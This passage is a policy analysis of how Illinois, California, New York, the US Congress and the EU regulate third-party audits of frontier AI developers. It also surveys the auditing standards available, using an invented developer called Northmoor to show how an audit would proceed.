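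The state doesn't get the full report either. If the agency or the Attorney General asks for access, Section 10 gives them the report "with redactions". The company must keep the unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the state's possession from public-records requests, so the drafters must have expected some full reports to reach officials, perhaps during a lawsuit. But Section 10(d) gives officials no right to demand one.

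Section 10 includes the rules on redaction, so an auditor can check whether the company was justified in removing material from its framework or transparency reports. But the company redacts the audit report after the auditor has signed it. No one outside the company has to review those redactions until the next annual audit, and if the company changes auditors, they could then be checked by a firm that had no part in the original report.

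### Penalties in Illinois

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties under the Act. The penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just large enough to qualify.

A company can be penalised for failing to have the audit done as Section 10(d) requires, for failing to publish or send a compliant document, or for breaking its own framework. A bad audit result is not in itself a violation, but a report describing a serious breach of the framework would give the Attorney General useful evidence to begin a case, from an audit the company paid for. This gives developers another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

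The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report. An auditor could still be disciplined by a professional body or sued under other laws, but Illinois hasn't created a regulator for these auditors.

### California's missing audit

Much of the Illinois Act closely follows the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026 and was the first state law on frontier developers' safety policies. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require an outside audit.

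SB 53 requires a company's framework to describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and its transparency reports to state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company can comply by disclosing that no outsider was involved. The state can penalise a company for breaking its framework, but it has to find out about the breach from an employee, an incident or its own investigation.

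In 2024 the California Legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual independent audits from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have let the Attorney General obtain the unredacted audit report on request, a stronger right than Illinois later gave its officials. EPIC, a privacy group, describes SB 53 as a pared-down version of SB 1047.

### SB 813: a state list of verifiers

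On 9 September 2026 Newsom approved two laws on AI auditing. The first, SB 813, does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates AI to engage a verifier or undergo an audit, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests instead that companies must now get audits.

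SB 813 directs California's Government Operations Agency to set up a way to recognise good auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs). By 1 January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designation, develop application requirements, and work out when to suspend or remove an IVO.

Applicants must show expertise in assessing AI risks and disclose the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage their conflicts of interest and are free of control by the companies they assess. IVOs can accept market-rate fees from those companies, as long as the fees don't depend on the result. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes to its governance or funding, starting a year or more after designation.

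The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These companies will therefore help shape the criteria for their own assessors. That is probably unavoidable for now because they have relevant knowledge, but it is a reason for the agency to publish each group's recommendations.

Earlier versions of SB 813 went further than the enacted law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) preserves a version in which approved private bodies would have certified AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. The enacted law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case, so a developer can still offer a good audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't create that presumption.

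The legislature also dropped a proposed "advanced safety standard". According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the standard would have set criteria for deciding whether a system went substantially beyond minimum compliance and achieved "demonstrable outcomes" for safety. The final law still expects IVOs to be able to assess risk, but it defines an audit as covering only the controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

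### AB 1405: a register of auditors

The other September law creates a public register of AI auditors, which the agency must open by 1 January 2029. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from that date without registering. The law restricts auditors and does not affect a developer that never commissions an audit.

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed for an AI system or model to comply with state law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so an audit of whether Anthropic follows its framework would probably count, even if Anthropic had volunteered for it. A test of how well a model can hack probably would not count if it didn't examine the company's controls. Many of METR's assessments combine the two kinds of work, so METR may want to settle with the agency,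 well before 2029, whether they count.

Registration is a lighter check than designation as an IVO. The auditor supplies contact details, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and a standard operating procedure that identifies the standards it applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. AB 1405 doesn't require the agency to examine the auditor's competence before registration, and the register must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse anyone on it. The public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

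The rules for the audit itself are more demanding. The report must cover the audit's scope, results and evidence, and whether the company followed any internal safety standards within that scope. It must also list anything within scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. Illinois should have copied this requirement. The auditor must keep the documents behind the results for at least ten years.

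Auditors may not assess systems or controls that they materially designed or ran. Anyone who worked at the company and had a significant role in what is being audited must wait 12 months after leaving before joining the audit team. Auditors may not seek a job with the company while auditing it. The final law lets them accept one as soon as the audit ends, unless the agency adopts a stricter rule. An earlier version would have extended the ban on seeking a job for 12 months after the audit.

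In California, licensed accountants who follow their profession's existing rules on independence and attestation count as meeting AB 1405's independence requirements. They also count as meeting its requirements for the contents of the report if they cover the right subject matter. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate regulation, but the accountants' rules were not written for frontier AI.

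AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the company but does not require the auditor to share it with anyone else. A company that commissions a covered audit in 2029 and dislikes the result can keep the report private, unless another law requires the company to publish it.

Business groups think California has moved too early. David London of BSA, a software industry group, told MLex that the state should build on national and international standards still under development. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, saw the laws as preparation for future audit requirements. The text of the laws better supports Gluck's reading, since a register of auditors is of limited use when almost no one in the state is required to hire one. Other states are moving more cautiously. The Virginia General Assembly ordered a study of whether to set up and license verification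 organisations, with a report due by 1 November 2026.

### New York's verifier bills

New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, requires large developers to publish frameworks and report incidents, and lets the state penalise developers that break their own frameworks. It does not require outside audits. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to add that requirement, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), on 15 May 2026. An identical bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), followed on 29 July. Both went to committee, and neither has become law. If neither passes before New York's two-year legislative session ends at the close of 2026, supporters would have to introduce the proposal again.

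The bills would require large developers to hire a third-party verifier every year. The verifier would assess whether the company has complied with its framework, where the framework needs more clarity or detail before anyone can assess compliance properly, whether the company's redactions were lawful, and whether its statements about catastrophic risk, to the public or to government, conflict with the verifier's findings.

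The question about clarity addresses a weakness in the Illinois law, which does not specifically require auditors to report promises that are too vague to check, though they can recommend improvements where there has been a material deviation. A New York verifier would have to identify any such promise. The company could leave it vague, but might have to explain why to regulators who had read the report.

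The New York bills would have a verifier compare public statements with private evidence every year. This would have been useful for Anthropic's August risk report, whose public version was more reassuring about the pace of AI research than the private one. A verifier would be expected to look for such differences. Illinois also prohibits misleading statements, and its auditors check compliance with the prohibition, but the New York bills make the comparison a separate task.

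New York officials could inspect the unredacted report on request, but the public would get only a summary. The verifier would have to publish this summary within 60 days of finishing the report and leave out anything that endangered trade secrets or security. In Illinois, the company prepares a redacted copy of the whole report for the public. A heavily redacted report could easily be less informative than a candid summary, so it's hard to know which state's residents would learn more.

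At first, a New York developer could choose any verifier as long as neither had a financial stake in the other. From 1 January 2029, it would have to choose one accredited by the state office responsible for the RAISE Act. By July 2028, the office would write rules on verifiers' expertise, their conflicts of interest and the access developers must give them. It could also bar a verifier's employees from working for a frontier developer for a period after they leave.

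### The FRONTIER Act and preemption

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. It would require frontier developers to meet national rules on transparency and third-party audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations, the same as in the Illinois Act. OpenAI supports the audit requirement. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had endorsed a federal mandate for third-party assessment of AI developers.

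The bill would also preempt, or override, state laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning frontier risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident reporting, according to MLex. New York's verifier bills would be clear candidates for preemption. Illinois has already enacted its audit duty, so whether the bill would override it would depend largely on what "new" means.

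A federal law appeals to companies because it would give them a single set of rules. OpenAI's Chris Lehane argued that Congress could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. This is a reasonable argument for a strong federal law, but a less convincing reason for states to wait. The bill hadn't advanced by September, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, a member of Congress will have to reintroduce it.

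The FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader framework, the Great American AI Act, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office explained when introducing the bill. A discussion draft of the broader act would preempt for three years state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. In December, Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reported that nobody had formally introduced the draft.

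Section 17 of the Illinois Act directs the state's emergency management agency to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance that developers can follow instead of the state's rules. To qualify, a federal rule must require independent third-party audits at least roughly as strict as those in Illinois, and similar incident reporting. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rule would also be breaking Illinois law. The voluntary federal testing arrangement of June 2026 wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't require anyone to undergo an audit.

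### Evaluators chosen by the state

California may soon go further than Illinois. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act. According to her office's *ASSURE Act* page (2026), the bill would strengthen SB 53 by placing state-assigned evaluators inside large frontier developers.

Anthropic invited its embedded evaluators. Under AB 1, the company could not choose its evaluators or end the arrangement. Auditors would then no longer fear losing a client, which is the most obvious pressure on them. But the result would depend heavily on whether the state could find enough qualified people while the companies being audited are also trying to hire them.

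AB 1 sets its threshold for a large developer at $100 million a year in spending on frontier AI research and development. This would cover a well-funded laboratory with little revenue so far, which the Illinois revenue test could miss. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a model internally as well as before releasing it. The state's emergency services office could issue emergency orders, including orders to suspend a model's training, use or release. An Illinois auditor can only report a problem, and the Illinois Act gives nobody the power to stop a model based on the auditor's findings.

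A companion bill, Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, would require monthly reports on how developers divide their computing power among risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers. Newsweek reports that these figures would be subject to independent verification. METR planned a similar check at Anthropic in 2026, but the company dropped it partway through. Both bills are at the very start of the legislative process and could change a great deal.

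### Europe: mostly self-assessment

The EU AI Act of 2024 takes much of its approach from product safety law. It places strict requirements on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and medical devices. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

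For most high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring software, the provider carries out this check itself. It reviews its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs a declaration that the system complies, and applies the CE mark. No outside body has to approve this beforehand, though regulators can inspect the documents later. New York City, by contrast, requires an outside bias audit of some automated hiring tools.

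An outside check means hiring a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has approved to carry out conformity assessments. Article 43 of the Act involves notified bodies for two main groups of systems. One is biometric systems, such as remote facial recognition. A provider of these systems may assess itself if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, technical standards that the EU accepts as a way to show compliance. If those standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only part of them, it must use a notified body. For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public regulator acts in place of the notified body.

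The other group is AI built into a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a lift. The AI is checked as part of the product's existing assessment, so if a medical device already needed a notified body, the same process covers its AI. In either group, a substantial change to the system generally requires a new assessment.

These duties are not yet in force. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the new dates hold, the first compulsory Illinois audits and the first EU assessments of Annex III systems will start within about a month of each other, although they cover very different things.

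### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which do not count as high-risk merely because they are powerful. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models and try to break their safeguards, but the Act itself lets them do this work in-house.

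The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but following it is the simplest way for a provider to show that it complies with the EU AI Act. Under its safety chapter, signatories commit to having qualified independent external evaluators test their systemic-risk models, in addition to their own testing.

A company doesn't need external evaluators for a particular risk if it can show that the model is at least as safe, in that respect, as another model that has already been through the process. It is also excused if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The Code gives a public call open for 20 working days as an example. A company that finds no one must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

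Both exceptions are sensible, because a minor update may not need a complete new round of testing and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the company is the first to decide whether each exception applies, and the shortage of evaluators will probably be worst for the newest and least understood risks. Signatories that used no external evaluator do have to justify this in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

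External evaluators under the Code do outcome testing. Their work is not an audit, because they don't sign a conclusion on whether the company obeyed the law or followed its framework. The Illinois audit includes a signed conclusion on compliance but doesn't explicitly require anyone to test a model. A developer operating in both places could end up with a different firm doing each kind of check.

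The AI Office sees any available reports from the evaluators, subject to their confidentiality terms, and the public may get a summary. The duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026. The Omnibus did not postpone either date. A provider that refuses to sign the Code, as Meta did when it came out, must still comply with the Act and show its compliance another way. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires annual outside audits of very large online platforms.

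### The duties compared

The table leaves out the FRONTIER Act, AB 1 and SB 27. "The company" means the developer or provider under examination.

| Duty | Who is checked | Against what | Who chooses the auditor | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315: annual audit from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Section 10 of the Act, including the company's own framework | The company | The company in full; the state and the public with redactions |
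| California SB 813 and AB 1405: no duty to be audited | Companies that commission a covered audit | Controls needed to comply with state law | The company, from registered auditors only from 2029 | The company, unless another law requires more |
| New York S10373 and A11636: annual verification, not enacted | Large frontier developers | The company's framework, redactions and public statements | The company, from accredited verifiers only from 2029 | The company in full; the state in full on request; the public in summary |
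| EU AI Act: self-assessment, from December 2027 | Providers of most Annex III systems | The Act's requirements for high-risk systems | No outside auditor | Regulators can request the documents |
| EU AI Act: notified body, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers of some biometric systems and some regulated products | The same requirements, plus product safety law where it applies | Usually the company, from approved bodies | The company; authorities learn of certificates granted or refused |
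| EU Code of Practice: external evaluators, with exceptions | Signatories with systemic-risk models | The model's systemic risks, with no audit conclusion | The company | The AI Office, subject to confidentiality; the public perhaps in summary |

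## The standards an auditor can apply

Illinois requires auditors of large frontier developers to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and leaves them to work out what those are. In US accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" is the name of a set of rules for auditing financial statements. Those rules cover matters such as checking inventory and confirming debts, and don't help an auditor assess a claim about biological weapons.

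Other standards come closer, but they serve different purposes. Some set requirements for the company, which the auditor can use as criteria. Others govern how auditors work or who may act as one. People in the industry call all of them "AI standards", so a company that has passed one kind of check can easily appear to have passed another.

### Standards for the company

The best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It covers AI management systems, which are the policies, roles, records and reviews an organisation uses to control its work on AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI and the possible effects on individuals, groups and society. It must also assign responsibilities, audit itself and fix the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls to consider. The standard sets no limit on any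 particular risk because it has to suit a hospital that buys a scheduling tool as well as a company that trains frontier models.

American businesses often ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines the supplier's controls over security and, if the supplier chooses, over availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. According to *A new frontier* in the Journal of Accountancy, reports on AI will probably look something like this. For a frontier developer, a SOC 2 report could be good evidence of who can copy the model weights, but it would contain little about what the model can do.

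The AICPA, the American accountants' institute, writes the SOC 2 criteria and is revising them. It is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). In November it also proposed changes to the rules on how a company describes the system under examination (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). The accounting firm KPMG expects the new criteria to cover emerging technologies such as AI.

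The harmonised standards for the EU AI Act are late. The European Commission originally wanted CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, to deliver them by April 2025. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted special measures to speed up the work, aiming to have the main standards available by the end of 2026. A draft on quality management, prEN 18286, went out for public comment that month, ahead of most of the others. A provider gets the full legal benefit of a standard only after the Commission has listed it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. The standards concern uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so they would be of limited help in auditing a frontier model even if they were all finished.

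STREAM is much narrower than any of these. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, sets out 28 criteria in six categories for what developers should report about tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. These include how the test relates to a real threat and how the developer graded the answers. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because developers' reports often contain too little for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied STREAM to three frontier model reports from spring 2025, all published before the standard.

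Version 1 of STREAM dates from August 2025 and covers only chemical and biological evaluations. It addresses disclosure and sets no safety threshold, so a developer could follow it fully while reporting that its model is extremely dangerous.

### From scope statement to surveillance audit

Suppose Northmoor, the invented developer, wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It starts by writing a scope statement, which defines the parts of the business that the certificate will cover. A scope of "Development and operation of the Northmoor assistant" could leave out models that only Northmoor's own researchers use, even though it sounds comprehensive. Northmoor chooses the scope, but the certifier must not let the certificate describe it misleadingly.

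Northmoor then assesses its risks and decides what to do about them, using its own criteria for which risks to accept. It writes a statement of applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and gives its reasons for including or leaving out each of the 38 in the annex. Before the certifier can finish, Northmoor must also have audited itself and had senior managers review the results.

The outside audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the documents and decide whether Northmoor is ready for stage 2. In stage 2 they check whether staff do what the documents describe, mostly by interviewing people and sampling records. They might pick one model, ask to see its impact assessment, and find out who approved it and what happened to any concerns recorded in it.

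The auditors grade each failure as major or minor. Northmoor has to correct a major failure before it gets the certificate, but an acceptable plan to correct a minor one is usually enough. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit makes the final decision.

The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return at least once a year for a surveillance audit, a shorter visit to check complaints, significant changes, earlier failures and a selection of other topics. Northmoor needs a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires.

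A customer who sees the certificate can reasonably conclude that Northmoor has a working management system within the stated scope, but not that anyone outside the company has tested any of its models. If Northmoor releases a new flagship model a month after the stage 2 audit, the certificate stays valid, and the auditors may not see any paperwork on that model for most of a year.

Suppose the flagship's safeguards then refuse only 90% of harmful requests. If Northmoor's procedures required a test before release and nobody ran it, the auditors should record a failure. But if staff ran the test, wrote down the result, and a manager with the proper authority accepted the risk, the management system worked as intended. Northmoor might then keep its certificate despite having broken its public promise of 99%.

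ACCA and EY's *AI assessments*, a paper by an accountants' body and a large accounting firm, distinguishes assessments of performance, such as a system's accuracy, from assessments of governance and of conformity with rules. It gives ISO/IEC 42001 as an example of overlap between governance and conformity assessments. Performance has to be assessed separately. To prevent confusion, the general rules for certifiers bar a company from putting the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself has passed.

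Anthropic announced in January 2025 that the assessment firm Schellman had certified it under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate is some evidence that Anthropic runs its AI work in an orderly way, but it isn't evidence about the risks of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out a year later.

### Standards for the auditor's work

ISAE 3000, the accountants' international standard, took its current form in 2013. It requires auditors to follow a professional code of ethics and belong to a firm with a system of quality management. They can use an outside expert on AI but remain responsible for the conclusion, so they need to understand enough of the expert's work to judge it. BABL AI, which sells AI audits, argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that the standard suits AI well because it exists for subjects that don't fit a financial audit. The second half of the paper's title, *What We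 Need is the Right Content*, fairly describes the problem, because the auditor still has to bring criteria for judging the AI system.

The AICPA's attestation standards serve a similar purpose in the United States. Under them, an accountant gives reasonable assurance in an "examination" and limited assurance in a "review". In a third type of engagement, "agreed-upon procedures", the accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without giving an overall conclusion.

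The American standards don't let an accountant do a mere review of internal controls or of compliance with a law. The Illinois Act doesn't specify a level of assurance, but it does require a conclusion on compliance, so an accountancy firm would have to give reasonable assurance under these standards. An AI testing organisation that isn't an accountancy firm could try to give less assurance and still call the result an audit, so the choice of auditor matters more than it appears to from the text of the Act.

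Accountants don't claim to have a full set of criteria for AI. EY's Richard Jackson told Journal of Accountancy that auditors look to frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001 but have to supplement them, sometimes in collaboration with software developers. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit software company, calls settling which criteria apply "scope negotiation". Such negotiation is sensible for ordinary products, since a mistake in booking a holiday matters less than one in heart surgery. It's more worrying when the audit concerns catastrophic risk and the company being audited negotiates the criteria.

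AEF-1 is a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, which last updated version 1 on 4 December 2025. METR staff helped to write it, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). The developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest and complete a checklist. An evaluator could meet all of these conditions and still use a poor test.

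In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that even the conditions on independence have many gaps. The employment question covers only whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who left the developer last month, or has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By contrast, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

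Bak-Coleman's example is an economist who left OpenAI for METR and then worked on the four-company report, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist doesn't mention the earlier job. METR had disclosed the hire and the previous employer in the *Progress Report*, but a reader of the checklist would have had to know to look there. Adding a question to the checklist about jobs held in the past few years would fix this with very little effort.

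The AI Evaluator Forum asked for more in a September 2026 open letter with over 100 signatories, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. According to the letter, organisations that place evaluators inside a frontier developer should have no other significant commercial business with such companies and should keep full editorial control. The letter is not binding, but a developer could write its conditions into a contract.

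There is less guidance on how to run the tests themselves. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, offers some for third-party evaluators. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union, so its guidance could become widely accepted. But the document covers only automated tests and leaves out red-teaming and AI agents, and an auditor of a frontier developer would badly need help with both.

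*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), from Carnegie Mellon University, comes closer to a complete method. It provides interview questions for everyone from executives to affected communities, a rubric for grading both procedures and results, and a report template that borrows from accountancy. The researchers tried the method on a tool that labels business documents and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing, then interviewed six practitioners. The early results were encouraging, but neither tool resembles a frontier model. Basic terms are also unsettled. Kim and colleagues use "audit" only for checks on outcomes, usually after a system is in use, and "assurance" for broader checks that include procedures. An Illinois audit would be closer to what they call assurance.

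### Standards for who may audit

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for the firms that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems by specifying what audit teams must know about AI and how to work out the length of an audit. Accreditation bodies use it to check certifiers.

The first accreditations and Anthropic's certificate are both older than ISO/IEC 42006. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba, an accounting and advisory firm that received its own the following May. The market is still growing, and O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reported another accounting firm's accreditation in July 2026. These firms have shown that they can audit a management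 system, but not that they could break through a model's safeguards.

A newer scheme combines the two kinds of work. In October 2026, the AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) announced a joint offering for AI systems and agents, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification against AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that involves technical tests every three months. Quarterly tests suit constantly changing software much better than an annual visit does. However, AIUC accredits the auditors who use its standard, whereas ISO leaves accreditation to separate bodies. The scheme also targets business risks, such as those a company faces when it deploys a customer-service agent.

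Outside these schemes, almost anyone can offer to assess a frontier developer. An accord that the White House reached with AI companies on 29 September 2026 calls for outside auditors or evaluators to check developers' safeguards. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The complaint is correct, though Desai runs Schellman, Anthropic's certifier, which would benefit if developers had to hire accredited firms.

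Governments have begun to set up schemes for recognising auditors. California will designate some auditors and register others, and Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 under which the state can select up to five verification organisations for a pilot. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists both among several schemes, including an Ohio bill for a voluntary licence. The FRONTIER Act would have the US Department of Commerce license the assessors of frontier developers. None of these schemes applies to an auditor hired for the Illinois audit.

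### What an Illinois auditor could use

| Document | What it governs | Status in December 2026 | Use with a catastrophic-risk claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company | Published December 2023 | Checking that a risk process exists; no limits on risk |
| SOC 2 criteria | The company | In use; revision open for comment until 15 January 2027 | Security of model weights and access |
| European harmonised standards | The company | Late; end of 2026 was the target for the main ones | Little, since they concern high-risk uses |
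| STREAM | The company's reporting | Version 1, August 2025 | Checking reports of chemical and biological tests |
| ISAE 3000 and US attestation standards | The auditor's work | In force | Rules on evidence and conclusions, but no AI criteria |
| AEF-1 | The auditor's work and independence | Version 1, updated December 2025 | Terms for access and disclosure |
| International Network's best practice | The auditor's work | Published July 2026 | Automated tests only |
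| ISO/IEC 42006 | Who may certify | Published July 2025 | Competence to audit a management system |

An accountancy firm could assemble a respectable audit of Northmoor from this material. It would examine Northmoor under the American attestation standards, using Section 10 of the Act and Northmoor's own framework as criteria. It would bring in AI specialists and could use AEF-1 when negotiating their access. Such an audit would be enough to check whether a named officer signed a risk review before every release.

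The 99% refusal rate is harder to verify because no document in the table specifies which harmful requests to send, how many to send, or how much effort a tester should put into disguising them. The auditor would have to design a method and defend it, and another auditor might use a different method and get 94%. At present, nobody can promise the consistency between auditors that ISAE 3000 requires.

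The auditor has no usable standard for judging Northmoor's promise that its thresholds are strict enough. ISO/IEC 42001 requires Northmoor to decide for itself which risks it will accept. A benchmark would have to come from a legislature, a regulator or some other body with the authority to choose one.

### Do the standards have to come first?

Opponents of the Illinois law thought these gaps were a reason to reject the audit requirement. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told legislators in May 2026 that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". Bos (2026), in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, argued that the bill created no way to develop the missing standards but exposed companies to penalties of up to $3 million. CCIA (2026), another trade group, asked the governor in June to veto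 the bill. Its sentence about the lack of a "credible or standardized ecosystem" was nearly identical to NetChoice's.

Bos also raised a problem that better auditors would not solve. The bill under discussion referred to "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and Bos asked whether a 0.1% chance was reasonable, or 0.01%. An auditor can't answer this by gathering evidence. Bos warned that the audit would become "theater", giving an appearance of accountability without much ability to assess compliance. A signed report can reassure people even when the work behind it was superficial.

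The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025) had made a similar case against California's AB 1405 the year before, noting that ISO and IEC's joint AI committee had already published more than 20 standards. It wanted companies to rely instead on tools such as impact assessments, which they can do themselves. Its members at the time included OpenAI, which later backed the Illinois law, and EY, which sells assurance, so the letter may not have reflected every member's views.

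The reply to Bos is that an auditing profession will not develop until companies have to hire auditors. In *Show Your Work* (2026), the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects the Illinois law to speed up work on standards and methods, and notes that the first audits are not due until 2028. It also considers the task modest, since the auditor mainly checks whether a company followed its own framework. These points answer much of Bos's objection, but they are less convincing where the framework contains a measurable promise, such as a refusal rate, or a promise too vague to check. The Center concedes that several developers' frameworks contain vague commitments, and suggests that the state's emergency management agency publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

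History gives this side some support. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) compares the law with the founding of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894; the Chicago Board of Trade's grading of grain; and the US Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934. Malackowski and Malackowski run an AI assurance company, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their first two examples are weak precedents for a mandate, because insurers and grain traders stood to lose money from bad measurements and wanted good ones for their own use.

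The securities laws are a closer match. In 1941, after a huge fraud at the drug company McKesson & Robbins that its auditors had missed, the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed "generally accepted auditing standards". The profession had guidance on particular procedures but no agreed list of standards. The accountants' institute drafted one in 1947, and its members approved it in 1948. Illinois has used the same phrase at about the same stage, before AI auditors have an agreed list of standards.

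A law can require audits before auditing standards exist. In the United States, standards for financial audits came about fifteen years after the first Securities Act, with a scandal in between, even though the country already had thousands of qualified accountants when the Act passed. AI auditing has far fewer qualified people to draw on and probably less time.

The European Union's high-risk rules, by contrast, depended heavily on harmonised standards. When the standards were late, the Union postponed the rules for hiring software and similar uses by sixteen months. Waiting for standards has drawbacks too, and an industry that dislikes a rule has little reason to hurry the standards that would bring it into force.

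On balance, there is a strong case for mandating audits early when they check whether a company did what it promised, because accountants already have methods for that. The case is weak for requiring auditors to judge whether catastrophic risk is acceptably low. Illinois mainly requires the first kind of audit, so calling its mandate "premature" is an exaggeration, though the early reports will probably vary considerably in quality. The independent study that Bos proposed would be useful alongside the first audits, but making it a condition for starting them could delay them indefinitely.

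### Where the auditors will come from

Brundage and colleagues find only a handful of organisations that specialise in evaluating frontier AI. Kalkar and colleagues add that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and the evaluators those companies already hire. Many of these people know one another and think about AI risk in similar ways. An honest auditor from this group could still fail to question an assumption that everyone in it shares.

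The large accounting firms have plenty of auditors but need technical staff. Malackowski and Malackowski think the firms will manage to hire them but will find it harder to fit the specialists' work into a proper audit method. They consider the AI testing organisations technically strong but unused to signing conclusions on compliance. They also suggest that many of these organisations' research relationships with developers would disqualify them in Illinois. That seems too strong, because the Act bans financial interests and doesn't mention research, though a lawyer might question whether METR's free model access counts as a financial interest.

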